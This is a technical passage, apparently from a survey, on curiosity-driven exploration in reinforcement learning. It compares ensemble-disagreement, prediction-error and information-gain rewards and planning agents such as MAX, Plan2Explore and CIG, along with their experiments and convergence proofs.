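Caron and colleagues model the noise directly. Each member of their ensemble predicts a mean and a variance, and the reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members' predictions. They tested this reward on a car in a valley, with stronger noise at high speeds and near the valley floor. An agent that planned with it reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 when the reward was the total entropy of the predictions, which includes the noise. With equal noise everywhere, the agent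 succeeded in 17 runs using the divergence and 10 using the entropy. The experiment shows that leaving noise in the reward is harmful, but it did not test plain disagreement, so it does not show how much dividing by the noise would add.

Learning progress corrects for noise without estimating it separately. In Hou and colleagues' method, one network predicts how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is the logarithm of that error minus the logarithm of the current one. A difference of logarithms depends only on the ratio of the errors, so the size of the noise cancels. In the example of an unknown mean, half the expected drop in the logarithm of the squared error from one more visit is

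$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+1/n}{1+1/(n+1)} = -\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right),$$

which is exactly the action's predicted information gain (PIG). The reward itself is retrospective, however, and a single reward can be far from the average. If the outcome is one number with Gaussian noise, the logarithm of its squared error has a standard deviation of 2.2, while the expected drop after 100 visits is 0.0001. Averaging over many pixels makes the reward more reliable.

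Each remedy therefore has a drawback. AMA and learning progress need fewer networks than an ensemble, but they cannot evaluate an action before the agent tries it. Caron and colleagues keep that ability, but their agent has to learn the noise from the same limited data as everything else. After only a few visits, a large error could come from noise or from ignorance, and an agent that attributes it to noise will leave too early. Dividing by noise can also exaggerate tiny differences between ensemble members where there is almost no noise.

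### Predictable in principle but too hard to learn

An outcome can be impossible for an agent to predict even if nothing about it is random. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* gives the example of a robot arm that moves a bunch of keys. The laws of mechanics determine where each key ends up, but predicting it is extremely difficult. An agent with a prediction-error reward could play with the keys forever. Here the prediction error comes from bias rather than noise.

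If all the members fail in the same way, for example by predicting the keys' average position, they agree, so the reward fades as it does for the television and the agent moves on. But members that are too simple for the task can also fail in different ways, like the networks in the earlier example that could each follow only one of two switches. Their disagreement then never fades, and the agent gets stuck on the keys again. None of the three noise experiments from 2019 tested a case like this.

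Even when disagreement fades, it may fade too early. Members that are too small or have trained too briefly may agree on an average, although a larger or longer-trained model could learn the keys from the same data. Their agreement shows only that these models have stopped learning different things, so the agent may leave the keys alone while they are still learnable.

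## Seeking uncertainty before reaching it: planning with predicted disagreement

The disagreement reward, $r_{\text{dis}}(s,a)$, can be computed before the robot arm acts, whereas a prediction-error reward requires the observed next state $s'$. The arm can therefore use disagreement to compare a thousand pushes before making one, or to search for a sequence of movements that would bring it to a state where its models disagree.

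### Coming back too late

An agent with a retrospective reward depends on luck to find anything new. Suppose the arm accidentally knocks a block off the table, and the agent's model predicts the fall badly. The reward is large, so the learning algorithm makes that movement more probable. But the model also trains on the fall. By the time the arm reliably knocks blocks off the table, the model can predict what happens and the reward has gone. The agent then has to unlearn the movement and wait for another accident. Shyam and colleagues call this problem *over-commitment*. They call agents that explore this way *reactive*, and those that seek out novelty in advance *active*.

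Leaving $s'$ out of the formula does not make an agent active. In most of the experiments in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximised the disagreement reward. That algorithm learns only from states the agent has visited and actions it has tried, so the agent must try a good action by chance before the algorithm can favour it. Conversely, an agent can plan with a prediction-error reward if it trains another network to predict the error, as Sekar and colleagues did for one of their comparison agents. Experiments often change both the reward and the way the agent uses it, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

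### Following the slope of disagreement

The most direct use of the property needs no search. Disagreement is a smooth function of the action, and the agent's own networks compute all of it. The agent can therefore calculate how a small change in the action would affect disagreement and adjust its policy accordingly.

Take two ensemble members that predict how far a block will slide when the arm pushes it with force $a$. One predicts $2a$ centimetres and the other $3a$. Each is $0.5a$ from their average, so the disagreement is $0.25a^2$ and its slope is $0.5a$. At $a = 1$ the slope is positive, so the arm should push harder. It has learned this without touching the block. If the policy $\pi_\psi$ has weights $\psi$ and outputs the action, the chain rule passes the slope on to the weights:

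$$\nabla_\psi\, r_{\text{dis}}(s,\pi_\psi(s)) = \frac{\partial r_{\text{dis}}}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\psi(s)}{\partial \psi}.$$

For prediction error, the slope would also depend on how $s'$ changes with $a$ in the environment, which the agent doesn't know. The usual workaround is an algorithm such as REINFORCE, which tries actions at random, observes their rewards, and makes the better ones more probable. Each trial yields a single number that doesn't show which change to the action would have raised it, so the method needs many trials.

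*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* alternates between training the ensemble to predict observed outcomes, with the policy fixed, and updating the policy by gradient ascent on the ensemble's disagreement, with the ensemble fixed. In a simulation with one object on a table, where a random action rarely touches the object, the policy learned to touch it about ten times faster this way than with REINFORCE. Both methods maximised the same reward, so the comparison isolates the benefit of using the disagreement's gradient.

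The researchers then moved to a real robot arm with seven joints and a camera that also records depth. For each action, the policy chose one of 224 × 224 points on the table, one of 16 angles, and whether to grasp or push, which makes about 1.6 million possible actions. Only three objects lay on the table at a time, so most actions would hit nothing. The arm practised with 20 objects and learned to make contact within 1,000 actions. They then tested the policy it had learned after 700 actions on ten new objects.

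| How the arm chose its actions | Share of actions that touched a new object |
|---|---|
| Disagreement, following its slope | 67% |
| At random | 17% |
| Prediction error, with REINFORCE | 1% |

Each policy took 80 test actions, so the shares correspond to roughly 54, 14 and 1 contacts. The advantage over random actions is clear. The 1% is harder to interpret, because that agent differed in both its reward and its learning algorithm. It did far worse than chance, which suggests that its policy had collapsed onto useless actions, and REINFORCE could have caused this as much as the prediction-error reward. The test also counts only contacts, which are necessary for learning about objects, and does not measure how well the agent could predict the objects' movements.

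Every action in this experiment was a complete grasp or push, so the arm never had to use one action to set up another. In principle, the method extends to longer sequences by feeding each predicted state back into the model and following the gradient through the whole chain. The researchers left that for later work because models that predict many steps ahead from images were hard to train.

### MAX: a policy for an imagined world

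MAX, the agent of Shyam and colleagues, looks several steps ahead by treating exploration as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in a world of its own making. That world has the same states and actions as the real one and starts from the agent's current state. Its reward is the divergence between the members' predictions. For each imagined step, the agent picks one of its $K$ models at random and draws the next state from that model's prediction, so the transition probabilities are

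$$\bar p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k(s' \mid s,a).$$

Any method that finds good policies for a real environment can find one in the imagined world, without any new real experience. The agent acts on that policy, adds the new transition to its data, retrains the models and rebuilds the imagined world. Little and Sommer's value iteration on predicted information gain worked the same way, but it used a table of every state, while MAX needs only an ensemble of models.

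The main experiment with discrete states used a chain of 50 states. The agent starts near the left end and can move one state left or right, but the two actions are swapped in about half the states, so it can't reach the far end by always choosing "right". An episode lasts 59 steps, and the chance of reaching the far end by random movement falls exponentially with the length of the chain. MAX used three networks and repeated a tree search after every step. Shyam and colleagues found that it tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two reactive agents had tried only 40% of them after 60 episodes.

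One of those reactive agents received a bonus the first time it tried each transition, based on a perfect record of its past transitions, so poor novelty detection cannot explain its result. However, both reactive agents learned without a model and also pursued a task reward at the ends of the chain, so the experiment compares two quite different kinds of agent.

A U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot allows a closer comparison. Here MAX had 32 networks, and one of its competitors used the same divergence as its reward but trained its policy only on transitions it had already experienced. MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, when the reactive agents were about halfway through. Both kinds of agent recalculated their rewards with the latest models, so outdated rewards do not explain the gap. But MAX's policy trained on many imagined episodes as well as the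 stored transitions, so some of its lead may come from having much more training overall.

Shyam and colleagues also tested whether the collected data were useful, using Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. After exploration, they trained policies inside the learned models to run and to flip. Data from random actions were enough for running, but flipping required directed exploration, and the active agents did better at it than the reactive ones.

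#### The price of a changing reward

A policy optimized for an earlier version of the ensemble sends the agent to places it has since learned about. To avoid this in the continuous environments, MAX discarded its policy and all its models every 25 steps and trained new ones from scratch. The maze experiment therefore required more than 450 rounds of training, each with 32 networks.

The size of the ensemble matters too. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) compares MAX with an agent that needs no ensemble and reports that MAX was ahead with 16 or more models but fell well behind with fewer. In robotics, a single model that learns from images can occupy a whole graphics processor, so running 16 may not be feasible.

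### Plan2Explore: disagreement in a compressed world

Plan2Explore reduces this computation by using separate networks for two tasks that MAX performs with the same ones. One world model predicts future steps, and an ensemble of small networks only estimates how uncertain each predicted step is. The agent starts with a few episodes of random behaviour and then repeats the following loop.

1. It compresses each camera image, 64 pixels square, into a code of 1,024 numbers. A recurrent network combines this code with the previous state and action into a compact state, which also retains information from earlier images.
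2. It trains the world model on all stored episodes. The model learns to reconstruct the images and to predict the next compact state without the next image.
3. It trains five one-step predictors on the same data. Each takes a compact state and an action and predicts the code of the next image.
4. It starts imagined rollouts from states in the stored episodes. The exploration policy acts inside the world model for 15 steps, and the reward at each step is the variance of the five predictions, multiplied by 10,000. A second network, the value network, estimates the rewards that would follow. The agent improves the policy by following the slope of the total reward back through the rollout.
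5. It lets the policy act in the real environment, stores what happens, and returns to the first step.

Step 4 extends the slope method to longer horizons, which had been left for later work. Compact states make this practical because the agent can imagine thousands of futures in parallel without generating images. The predictors add little computation because each has only two hidden layers.

Plan2Explore can also keep its policy from one round to the next, because each round scores the imagined steps with the current ensemble. Once the predictors have learned what happens in a place, imagined visits there lose their reward, so the agent doesn't have to return to learn that the place is no longer novel. The policy still takes some time to adjust.

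#### Fifteen steps against one

To find out how much the planning contributes, Sekar and colleagues built a variant called Retrospective Disagreement, which is identical to Plan2Explore except that its imagined rollouts are one step long instead of 15. They let each agent explore for 3.5 million steps and then tested it zero-shot on each task. The scores below are out of 1,000. The comparison includes the agent that planned with a learned prediction of its own prediction error.

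| Task | Disagreement, 15 steps | Disagreement, 1 step | Prediction error, 15 steps | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: run | 784 | 9 | 496 | 1 |
| Pendulum: swing up | 793 | 1 | 57 | 17 |
| Cart-pole: swing up | 760 | 701 | 747 | 516 |
| Walker: walk | 911 | 539 | 889 | 766 |
| Average over all eight tasks with results for every agent | 637 | 227 | 442 | 218 |

With one-step rollouts, exploring by disagreement was hardly better than moving at random. Prediction error with planning did almost twice as well as disagreement without planning, so on these tasks planning mattered more than the choice between the two rewards.

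The variant's name is misleading, though, because its reward still comes from the ensemble, before any outcome is observed. The experiment therefore measures the value of looking further ahead, rather than comparing predicted rewards with retrospective ones. The variant's poor results may also have another cause, since one-step rollouts may be a poor way to train a policy whatever the reward. Sekar and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the exploration policy 5 or 15 times as much training, and the variant still did far worse. They did not test whether one-step rollouts would also do badly with an ordinary task reward.

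In another experiment, a Plan2Explore-style agent trained on data collected by a disagreement agent without a world model ran less well than one trained on Plan2Explore's own data. This is closer to a real comparison of active and reactive exploration, but it covers only the running task, and the two explorers used different learning algorithms.

#### When every reward can look ahead

Keller and colleagues removed this difference between agents in their 2026 comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards. Every agent used a world model of the same general type as Plan2Explore's, and every exploration policy trained on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. An imagined step has no observed outcome, so their plain prediction-error reward compares a separate predictor's output with the next state that the world model imagines. In effect, the reward measures disagreement between two models.

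Under these conditions the rewards performed similarly. Averaged over nine settings, disagreement improved performance on later tasks by 19.8%, MAX's divergence by 18.0%, plain prediction error by 17.7% and random network distillation (RND) by 20.1%. Much of the advantage that earlier papers attributed to disagreement may therefore have come from planning, at least in environments without a noisy television. Disagreement still has the advantage that it needs no observed or imagined outcome to compare with.

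When Sekar and colleagues adapted MAX to images, it averaged only 172 on the eight tasks above, less than random actions did. They had replaced its full models with small one-step predictors because full models would have required too much computation. MAX's divergence nearly matched disagreement in the later comparison, so the poor score was probably due to that adaptation rather than a flaw in the divergence.

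### How far ahead the agent can see

One-step rollouts have the same weakness as greedy choice by PIG in Little and Sommer's Mazes. Suppose an unexplored room lies four steps beyond the last place the agent has visited, at the end of a corridor that all five predictors agree about. One-step rollouts never reach the room, but 15-step rollouts do, and the policy learns to go there.

If the room is 20 steps away, Plan2Explore has the same problem at a larger scale. Its value network can pass rewards back over longer distances, but it learns only from imagined states within 15 steps of a stored one. The agent may still reach the room in stages if something along the way causes disagreement, but this is hard when the route includes a long familiar stretch.

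Longer rollouts would let an agent plan further ahead, but each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. In the maze experiments with MAX, Shyam and colleagues could not get any of their agents to perform tasks using the learned models, even with larger networks and longer training, so they measured only how much of the maze each agent had visited. They attribute the difficulty partly to compounding errors.

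Some of these errors do less harm in exploration than in a task. If the model predicts an unfamiliar place that does not exist, the agent sets out for it, ends up somewhere else and collects the data that correct the model, though the trip may be wasteful. The opposite error, the drift back to familiar states that Berger and colleagues found, does more harm. If the predicted path into the new room leads back into a known one, the agent expects no reward for going, so it never collects the data that would show the mistake.

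Like value iteration on PIG, MAX treats the reward as fixed while it plans. In the chain, it sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones.

### What newer agents have changed

MAX and Plan2Explore must both choose which predicted future to follow. MAX draws a random ensemble member at each step, and Plan2Explore follows its single world model. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) leave this choice to the planner. Their method, SoftAE, searches over both actions and the outcomes that are plausible under the ensemble, looking for the combination that leads to the most uncertainty. The robot therefore tries to reach an unfamiliar posture if there is any plausible way to do so. Some of these plans will fail, but each failure shows that the optimistic prediction was wrong.

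Soft robots are a good test of directed exploration because random movement gets them almost nowhere. In a simulated flexible arm, independent random forces tend to cancel out, so the arm stays near its resting position. SoftAE collected data far more evenly across the arm's reach than random movement did. A model trained on random movements had 4.6 times the prediction error of SoftAE's model on 17,451 transitions that neither had seen. Even with five times as much experience, the random agent did much worse on the harder of two reaching tasks. SoftAE also worked on a real arm driven by air pressure. These results show that directed exploration works better than random movement here, but they don't isolate the contribution of optimistic planning.

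Another change concerns what is worth being uncertain about. A robot at a desk can find plenty of disagreement by striking the surface at different speeds, although most people would try the drawer. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, add a human-like preference to Plan2Explore's reward. They first collect images with Plan2Explore and ask GPT-4 which of two images is more interesting, over many pairs. From the answers they train a reward function, and the world model then learns to predict that reward for imagined states. The total reward for an imagined step is

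$$r = \hat r_{\text{interest}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}.$$

The weight $\beta$ is small while the predicted interest is below a threshold and larger above it, and the threshold adjusts to recent values. The agent therefore first heads for something interesting, such as a key, and then tries actions whose outcomes it is unsure about, such as picking the key up. In a simulated desk and in dungeon games, SENSEI interacted with objects more than Plan2Explore did. The agent still plans for disagreement, but its reward no longer comes only from its own experience.

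Two agents from 2026 changed how planning works, though both have more guidance than an agent exploring without a task. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) presents RECON, which learns by imitating an expert and has a separate policy for exploring. At the end of each imagined exploration, RECON's main policy takes over, still in imagination, to test whether it could return to behaviour like the expert's. The explorer can then avoid places from which it could not recover, whereas a retrospective reward would give no advance warning of them.

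*Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses no disagreement ensemble. Its agent, SDI, imagines several action sequences from the same state and measures how much their total rewards differ. It divides this spread by the variation it finds when it repeatedly imagines its policy's own sequence, to account for differences due to chance. This ratio indicates where the choice of action matters, whereas ensemble disagreement indicates where the models lack data. SDI replaces its policy's action with a planned one only if the plan's predicted advantage, measured on the same scale, is large enough. In tests from identical starting states, this check preserved more of the policy's successes and rescued more of its failures than following every plan did.

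## Learning the same thing twice: information gain over a whole sequence of actions

Plan2Explore scores an imagined rollout by adding up the ensemble's disagreement at each of its 15 steps. The ensemble learns nothing during the imagined rollout, so its disagreement about a push is the same the fifteenth time as the first. A plan to push the red block the same way fifteen times therefore earns the full reward fifteen times, although the ensemble would learn most of what it could from the first few real pushes.

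Suppose the arm doesn't know the average result of a push, its disagreement about that average is 1, and the noise variance is also 1. One push provides $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or 0.35 nats, of information. Repeating the same push $n$ times provides $\tfrac12\ln(1+n)$, so fifteen pushes provide 1.39 nats, but scoring each one as if it were the first gives a sum of 5.20. If the arm instead pushes five different blocks once each and then waits, it gains 1.73 nats, assuming the result for one block gives no information about the others. The arm should choose the five blocks, but the summed reward is three times as high for the repeated push.

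Few plans repeat an action exactly, but many include actions that provide much of the same information. For example, when a four-legged robot is still learning to walk, each step helps fill much the same gap in its model of its gait.

### Counting only what is new

The *chain rule* for mutual information gives the correct total. Let $D$ be the data so far and $s_{<t}$ the states that the plan reaches before step $t$. Then

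$$I(\theta; s_{1:T} \mid D) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\theta; s_t \mid s_{<t}, D).$$

Each term measures only the information that step $t$ would give an agent that had already learned from the earlier steps. VIME's objective, from Houthooft and colleagues, has the same form because each step's gain also depends on the history before it.

For the coin of unknown bias, the first flip provides 0.279 bits about the bias and the second, given the first, provides 0.197 bits, for a total of 0.476. Counting the second flip as if it were the first would give 0.557 bits. The excess of 0.082 bits equals the predicted information gain (PIG) of the first flip, because PIG is the mutual information between one outcome and the next, which a simple sum counts twice.

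As long as each outcome has its own independent noise, the simple sum is never less than the true total. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) acknowledges the difference but uses the simple sum, because computing the true total would require updating the model along the planned path. The simple sum was good enough to guide exploration in that paper.

### Planning with beliefs that will change

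*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) works out how an agent should act to gain as much information as possible over its lifetime. It measures the gain from an observation by its Bayesian surprise. It proves that the expected gain from a sequence of actions equals the expected gain from the first action plus the expected gain from the rest, computed with the beliefs the agent will hold after the first.

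Once the agent knows the outcomes, the gains from individual steps need not add up to the overall gain. In the earlier example of an agent that is 90% sure its coin favours heads, a tail makes both kinds of coin equally probable, with a surprise of 0.74 bits. If a head follows, the agent is 90% sure again, with a surprise of 0.53 bits. The two surprises sum to 1.27 bits, but the overall gain is zero because the agent's beliefs are back where they started. If a second tail had followed instead, the overall gain would have been 2.54 bits. After the first tail, the agent considers a head and a tail equally likely, so its expected overall gain is the average of 0 and 2.54, which is 1.27 bits, as the theorem requires.

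Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent can treat information gains as additive rewards only when planning ahead. An agent that adds up its information gains afterwards can collect reward for changing its beliefs and then changing them back.

They also derived the best possible plan. Let $h$ be the agent's history, $g(a \mid h)$ the expected information gain of action $a$, and $hao$ the history after action $a$ and observation $o$. With $\tau$ actions left, the value of an action is

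$$q_\tau(h,a) = g(a \mid h) + \sum_o p(o \mid h,a)\,\max_{a'} q_{\tau-1}(hao, a').$$

Little and Sommer's value iteration also plans ahead, but it keeps each action's reward fixed throughout the plan. Here the agent updates its beliefs inside the plan, so an action it has already imagined is worth less the next time. Always choosing the action with the highest $q_\tau$ is optimal for any fixed lifespan. But this takes a lot of computation, because each further step multiplies the number of histories by the number of actions times the number of possible observations. In one of Little and Sommer's Dense Worlds, with 4 actions and 10 states, a plan of 15 steps involves about $10^{24}$ histories.

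For worlds small enough to tabulate, Sun and colleagues therefore proposed freezing the gains at their current values, solving an ordinary planning problem, taking one action, and then updating everything. They proved that the resulting error is at most a constant divided by $c^2$, where $c$ is the count for the action the agent has tried least, including counts from its prior. The gains shrink only in proportion to $1/n$, so the error eventually becomes negligible compared with the gains, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other.

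This is reassuring about agents that plan with frozen rewards, but mainly late in exploration, when one more visit changes little. Early on, $c$ is small and a single visit may remove most of the uncertainty about an action. An agent with neural networks also has the most to gain from a good plan at this early stage.

### From an ensemble to a single matrix

Retraining an ensemble after every imagined step would be far too slow, but if the agent's uncertainty is Gaussian, it can calculate how much information two observations share without retraining. The entropy of several jointly Gaussian numbers with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is $\tfrac12\ln\det(2\pi e\Sigma)$, and the determinant shrinks as the numbers become more correlated. For two outcomes with variance 1.1 each, the determinant of $\Sigma$ is 1.21 if they are independent and 0.21 if their covariance is 1.

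*Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) used this formula with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions with exact formulas for its uncertainty. The agent chose actions to learn the best way to do a given task, and it discounted observations that would repeat each other. But Gaussian processes work only for states described by a few numbers.

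Joseph and colleagues apply the same idea to Plan2Explore's ensemble in their conditional information gain (CIG) reward. As in Plan2Explore, they assume $M$ equally probable members and a fixed noise variance $\sigma^2$, so the agent again has to maximise the entropy of a mixture of $M$ Gaussians, now over the whole rollout. They replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Since a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, the result is an upper bound on the ensemble's information gain.

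The covariance is $\sigma^2 I + C$, where $C$ describes how the members differ. Let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between member $k$'s prediction at step $t$ and the ensemble's average prediction. If each prediction has $d$ numbers, $C$ consists of $d \times d$ blocks, one for each pair of steps:

$$C_{jt} = \frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)}\,\big(\delta_k^{(t)}\big)^{\!\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ contains much less information than its size suggests, because its *rank*, the number of independent directions it covers, is at most $M-1$. $C$ is built from $M$ vectors, one per ensemble member, each containing that member's differences from the ensemble average at all $T$ steps. These vectors sum to zero, so any one of them is determined by the others. With five members, $C$ covers at most four directions, while a rollout of 15 steps with 1,536 predicted numbers each has 23,040 dimensions.

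A single step can use up all four directions. If one of the five networks must be right, one detailed observation will usually show which, leaving nothing to learn from the other 14 steps. The bound is then almost useless for comparing plans.

#### The step that gives up the bound

To get around this, Joseph and colleagues replace each block with its trace:

$$K_{jt} = \operatorname{tr}(C_{jt}) = \frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)}\cdot\delta_k^{(t)}.$$

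The new matrix $K$ has only one row and one column per step. Its diagonal contains the ordinary disagreement at each step. An off-diagonal entry is large if the members differ in the same way at both steps, and zero if their differences at the two steps are orthogonal. The rank of $K$ can be as high as the smaller of $T$ and $(M-1)d$. With five members and at least 200 predicted numbers, the second figure is 800 or more, so all 15 steps can contribute. The score for the whole rollout is

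$$\ln\det\tilde K, \qquad \tilde K = K + \sigma^2 d\, I.$$

The term $\sigma^2 d$, called the *ridge*, is the total noise variance over the $d$ predicted numbers.

This trace reduction collapses each block to one number, which can raise or lower the log-determinant, so the CIG score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information gain. Joseph and colleagues note that the score would still rank plans as the bound does if every block were a multiple of the identity matrix. But a nonzero block of that form has rank $d$, and with five members no block can exceed rank four, so the exception does not cover their own agent. More disagreement still never lowers the score, and each addition to $K$ still has diminishing returns.

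Giving up the bound may still be sensible. The five networks are a small sample of those that fit the data, so there is usually more to learn after the first informative step, and CIG continues to reward learning it. If the five were the only possibilities, the agent would be right to stop exploring once it knew which one was correct.

### A reward for each step

To train a policy, the agent needs a reward at every step rather than one score for the rollout. The *Cholesky factorisation* writes $\tilde K$ as $LL^\top$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal. The determinant of $\tilde K$ is then the product of the squared diagonal entries of $L$, so its logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

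$$r_t = 2\ln L_{tt} = \ln\!\big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - k_t^\top \tilde K_{<t}^{-1} k_t\big).$$

Here $k_t$ contains the entries of $K$ that link step $t$ to earlier steps, and $\tilde K_{<t}$ is the part of $\tilde K$ for those earlier steps. The subtracted term is the disagreement at step $t$ that the earlier steps would already resolve. Later steps do not appear in the formula, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use the reward.

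Consider two steps that each have a disagreement of 1, with a ridge of 0.1. The reward for the first step is $\ln 1.1$, or about 0.10. If the second step repeats the first, the entry that links them is also 1, and its reward is

$$\ln\!\left(1.1 - \frac{1}{1.1}\right) = \ln 0.191 \approx -1.66.$$

If the second step is orthogonal to the first, the linking entry is zero and the reward is again about 0.10. Repeating the same step more times reduces the reward further.

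| Step | Disagreement | CIG reward if all steps repeat the first | CIG reward if all steps are orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.66 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.91 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 1 | −2.23 | 0.10 |

The repeated rewards approach $\ln 0.1$, or −2.30, the reward for a step with no disagreement. Subtracting this floor and halving the result converts the rewards to nats, giving 1.20 for the first step and 0.32 for its repetition. These values exactly match the gains from the chain rule when each step has one predicted number and the uncertainty is Gaussian.

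The correction matters mainly where the agent still has much to learn. Late in AntMaze training, earlier steps accounted for 10–25% of the disagreement at the most uncertain steps and almost none of it at familiar ones. The correction adds less than 1% to the computation and about 10% to the running time.

CIG still falls short of Sun and colleagues' plan in two ways. It corrects for repetition only within one 15-step rollout, so the agent may plan the same test again in the next rollout if the ensemble has not yet trained on the result. The imagined policy also cannot adjust its actions to what the agent would have learned earlier in the rollout.

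### Tests without a distraction

Five of Joseph and colleagues' twelve tasks include an unlearnable distraction, and only the two pure ensemble rewards consistently performed well on them. The other seven test whether the correction helps in ordinary conditions. Since CIG and Plan2Explore use the same ensemble, any difference in their results comes from the reward formula. Each agent had five runs per task.

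| Task without a distraction | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross seven rooms | CIG succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore |
| Fetch a key to a locked room | CIG and APT were about equal, with Plan2Explore somewhat behind |
| Get past locked and blocked doors | APT succeeded about twice as often as CIG |
| AntMaze | CIG reached full coverage first, closely followed by the product of E3B and disagreement |
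| Rearrange three cubes | CIG led by a wide margin, with Plan2Explore second |
| Nine-button puzzle | CIG, APT and ICM were about equal, and Plan2Explore was behind them |
| Desk with a drawer, window, buttons and block | Plan2Explore and RND reached full coverage before CIG |

In the continuous-control tasks, CIG improved most on Plan2Explore in AntMaze and with the cubes. This fits the theory, because successive steps in those tasks often test the same thing, such as how the robot's own body moves. The desk task had so few things to discover that most agents found them quickly, and avoiding repetition did not help.

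APT succeeded with the blocked doors for a different reason. It rewards the agent for visiting varied states, which suits a task whose objects are spread around the maze. In other tasks, variety alone was not enough. E3B also visited many different places in each episode of the grid worlds but rarely completed a task. In the button puzzle, APT needed about ten times as many button presses as CIG to find a similar number of configurations.

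To combine the results from all twelve tasks, Joseph and colleagues divided each score by the best score on that task. CIG had the highest median, mean and interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores), and the confidence interval for its interquartile mean did not overlap with any other agent's. On a randomly chosen task, CIG had at least a 79% chance of beating any given competitor. These figures overstate its advantage in ordinary environments over the agents without ensembles, because nearly half the tasks had a distraction that made most of those agents fail. The comparison with Plan2Explore is fairer, but in a later study plain disagreement did better than CIG.

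An ablation in AntMaze also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the trace reduction, the robot stopped reaching new parts of the maze early in training and never recovered. Without the correction for earlier steps, it still explored the maze but took longer. Removing the ridge as well made no clear difference. The trace reduction was therefore the most important part of CIG in this test, even though it has no formal justification as a bound, but one maze is not much evidence.

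### What has been proved about exploring this way

A simple sum of gains can still lead an agent to learn everything it can reach. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, proved this for an agent called OpAx. Let $v_j(s_t,a_t)$ be the agent's epistemic variance about predicted number $j$ at step $t$, as it stands before the episode begins. OpAx maximises the right-hand side of

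$$I(\theta; s_{1:T} \mid D) \;\le\; \frac12\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{v_j(s_t,a_t)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Adding up the information gain of each action can count the same information more than once, which wastes time but does not leave permanent gaps in what the agent learns. As the agent keeps testing one thing, its uncertainty about that thing falls, until another plan has a higher sum. Once even the best plan has a sum near zero, there is little left to learn anywhere the agent can go.

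The agent must also plan with a model that may be wrong. OpAx plans optimistically, so the agent heads for an informative state if there is any plausible way to reach it. SoftAE later applied this optimistic planning to soft robots.

Sukhija and colleagues first prove a general result. The information that the best policy could still gain after $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$\beta_N\, T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{MC}_N}{N}},$$

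where $\mathcal{MC}_N$ is the largest total epistemic variance that the model could report on any $N$ episodes of data, with each episode scored before the model learns from it. The result assumes Gaussian noise of equal size everywhere and a *calibrated* model. Calibrated means that, with high probability, the true dynamics stay within $\beta_N$ times the model's stated uncertainty of its prediction, in every state, for every action and after every episode. The bound shrinks only if $\mathcal{MC}_N$ and $\beta_N$ grow slowly enough.

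For Gaussian processes, they show that the agent's uncertainty converges to zero for every state and action it can reach within an episode. This requires that the true dynamics belong to the family of functions the process can represent, with a limit on their complexity, and that the process be of a suitably smooth type. The result still holds for some types of process when the noise is not Gaussian, but the bound then grows exponentially with episode length.

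Neither result covers neural ensembles as people train them in practice. Calibration is an assumption for these ensembles, and in some cases there is strong evidence against it. A large enough $\beta_N$ can correct an ensemble whose disagreement is too small by a constant factor, as in Young's linear models, but not one whose members all make the same wrong prediction, because their disagreement is zero and scaling it has no effect. Khan and Šiljak's world models came close to this failure on the slippery floor. There is also no known bound on $\mathcal{MC}_N$ for neural networks in general.

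OpAx nevertheless worked with ensembles in experiments. On a simulated pendulum, the ensemble's uncertainty fell faster with OpAx than with random actions, and slightly faster than with planners that were not optimistic. This result does not show whether that uncertainty was calibrated. The learned models also let the agent solve new tasks zero-shot, including throwing and flipping blocks with a simulated arm, where OpAx did at least as well as the best competitors. But non-optimistic planners often did about as well, so optimism seems to matter more for the proof than for performance on these tasks.

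Caron and colleagues prove that the reward for information gain fades, assuming Gaussian noise, a prior that does not rule out the true dynamics, and technical conditions that make the agent's beliefs converge to the truth as data accumulate. If the agent also has a task reward, the value it assigns to each state then converges to the value from the task alone, so curiosity does not permanently distort its behaviour. The proof does not show that an agent following the reward would collect the data needed for its beliefs to converge. OpAx's theorem for Gaussian processes does show this in its own setting.

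Caron and colleagues also give a rate for Gaussian processes. If the dynamics have smoothness $\alpha$ and depend on $D$ inputs, the information gain falls in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(2+D/\alpha)}$$

after $n$ observations. With one state number, one action number and $\alpha = 2$, halving the gain takes 8 times as much data. If the same formula applied to an arm with 58 state numbers and 4 action numbers, halving it would take more than 8 billion times as much. This rate is for the hardest functions of a given smoothness and for data that the agent does not choose, so a good explorer could do better. It does show that a guarantee of eventual convergence says little about what a robot can learn in a day. Caron and colleagues use ensembles as a cheaper approximation to exact Bayesian models, and their proofs do not extend to that approximation.

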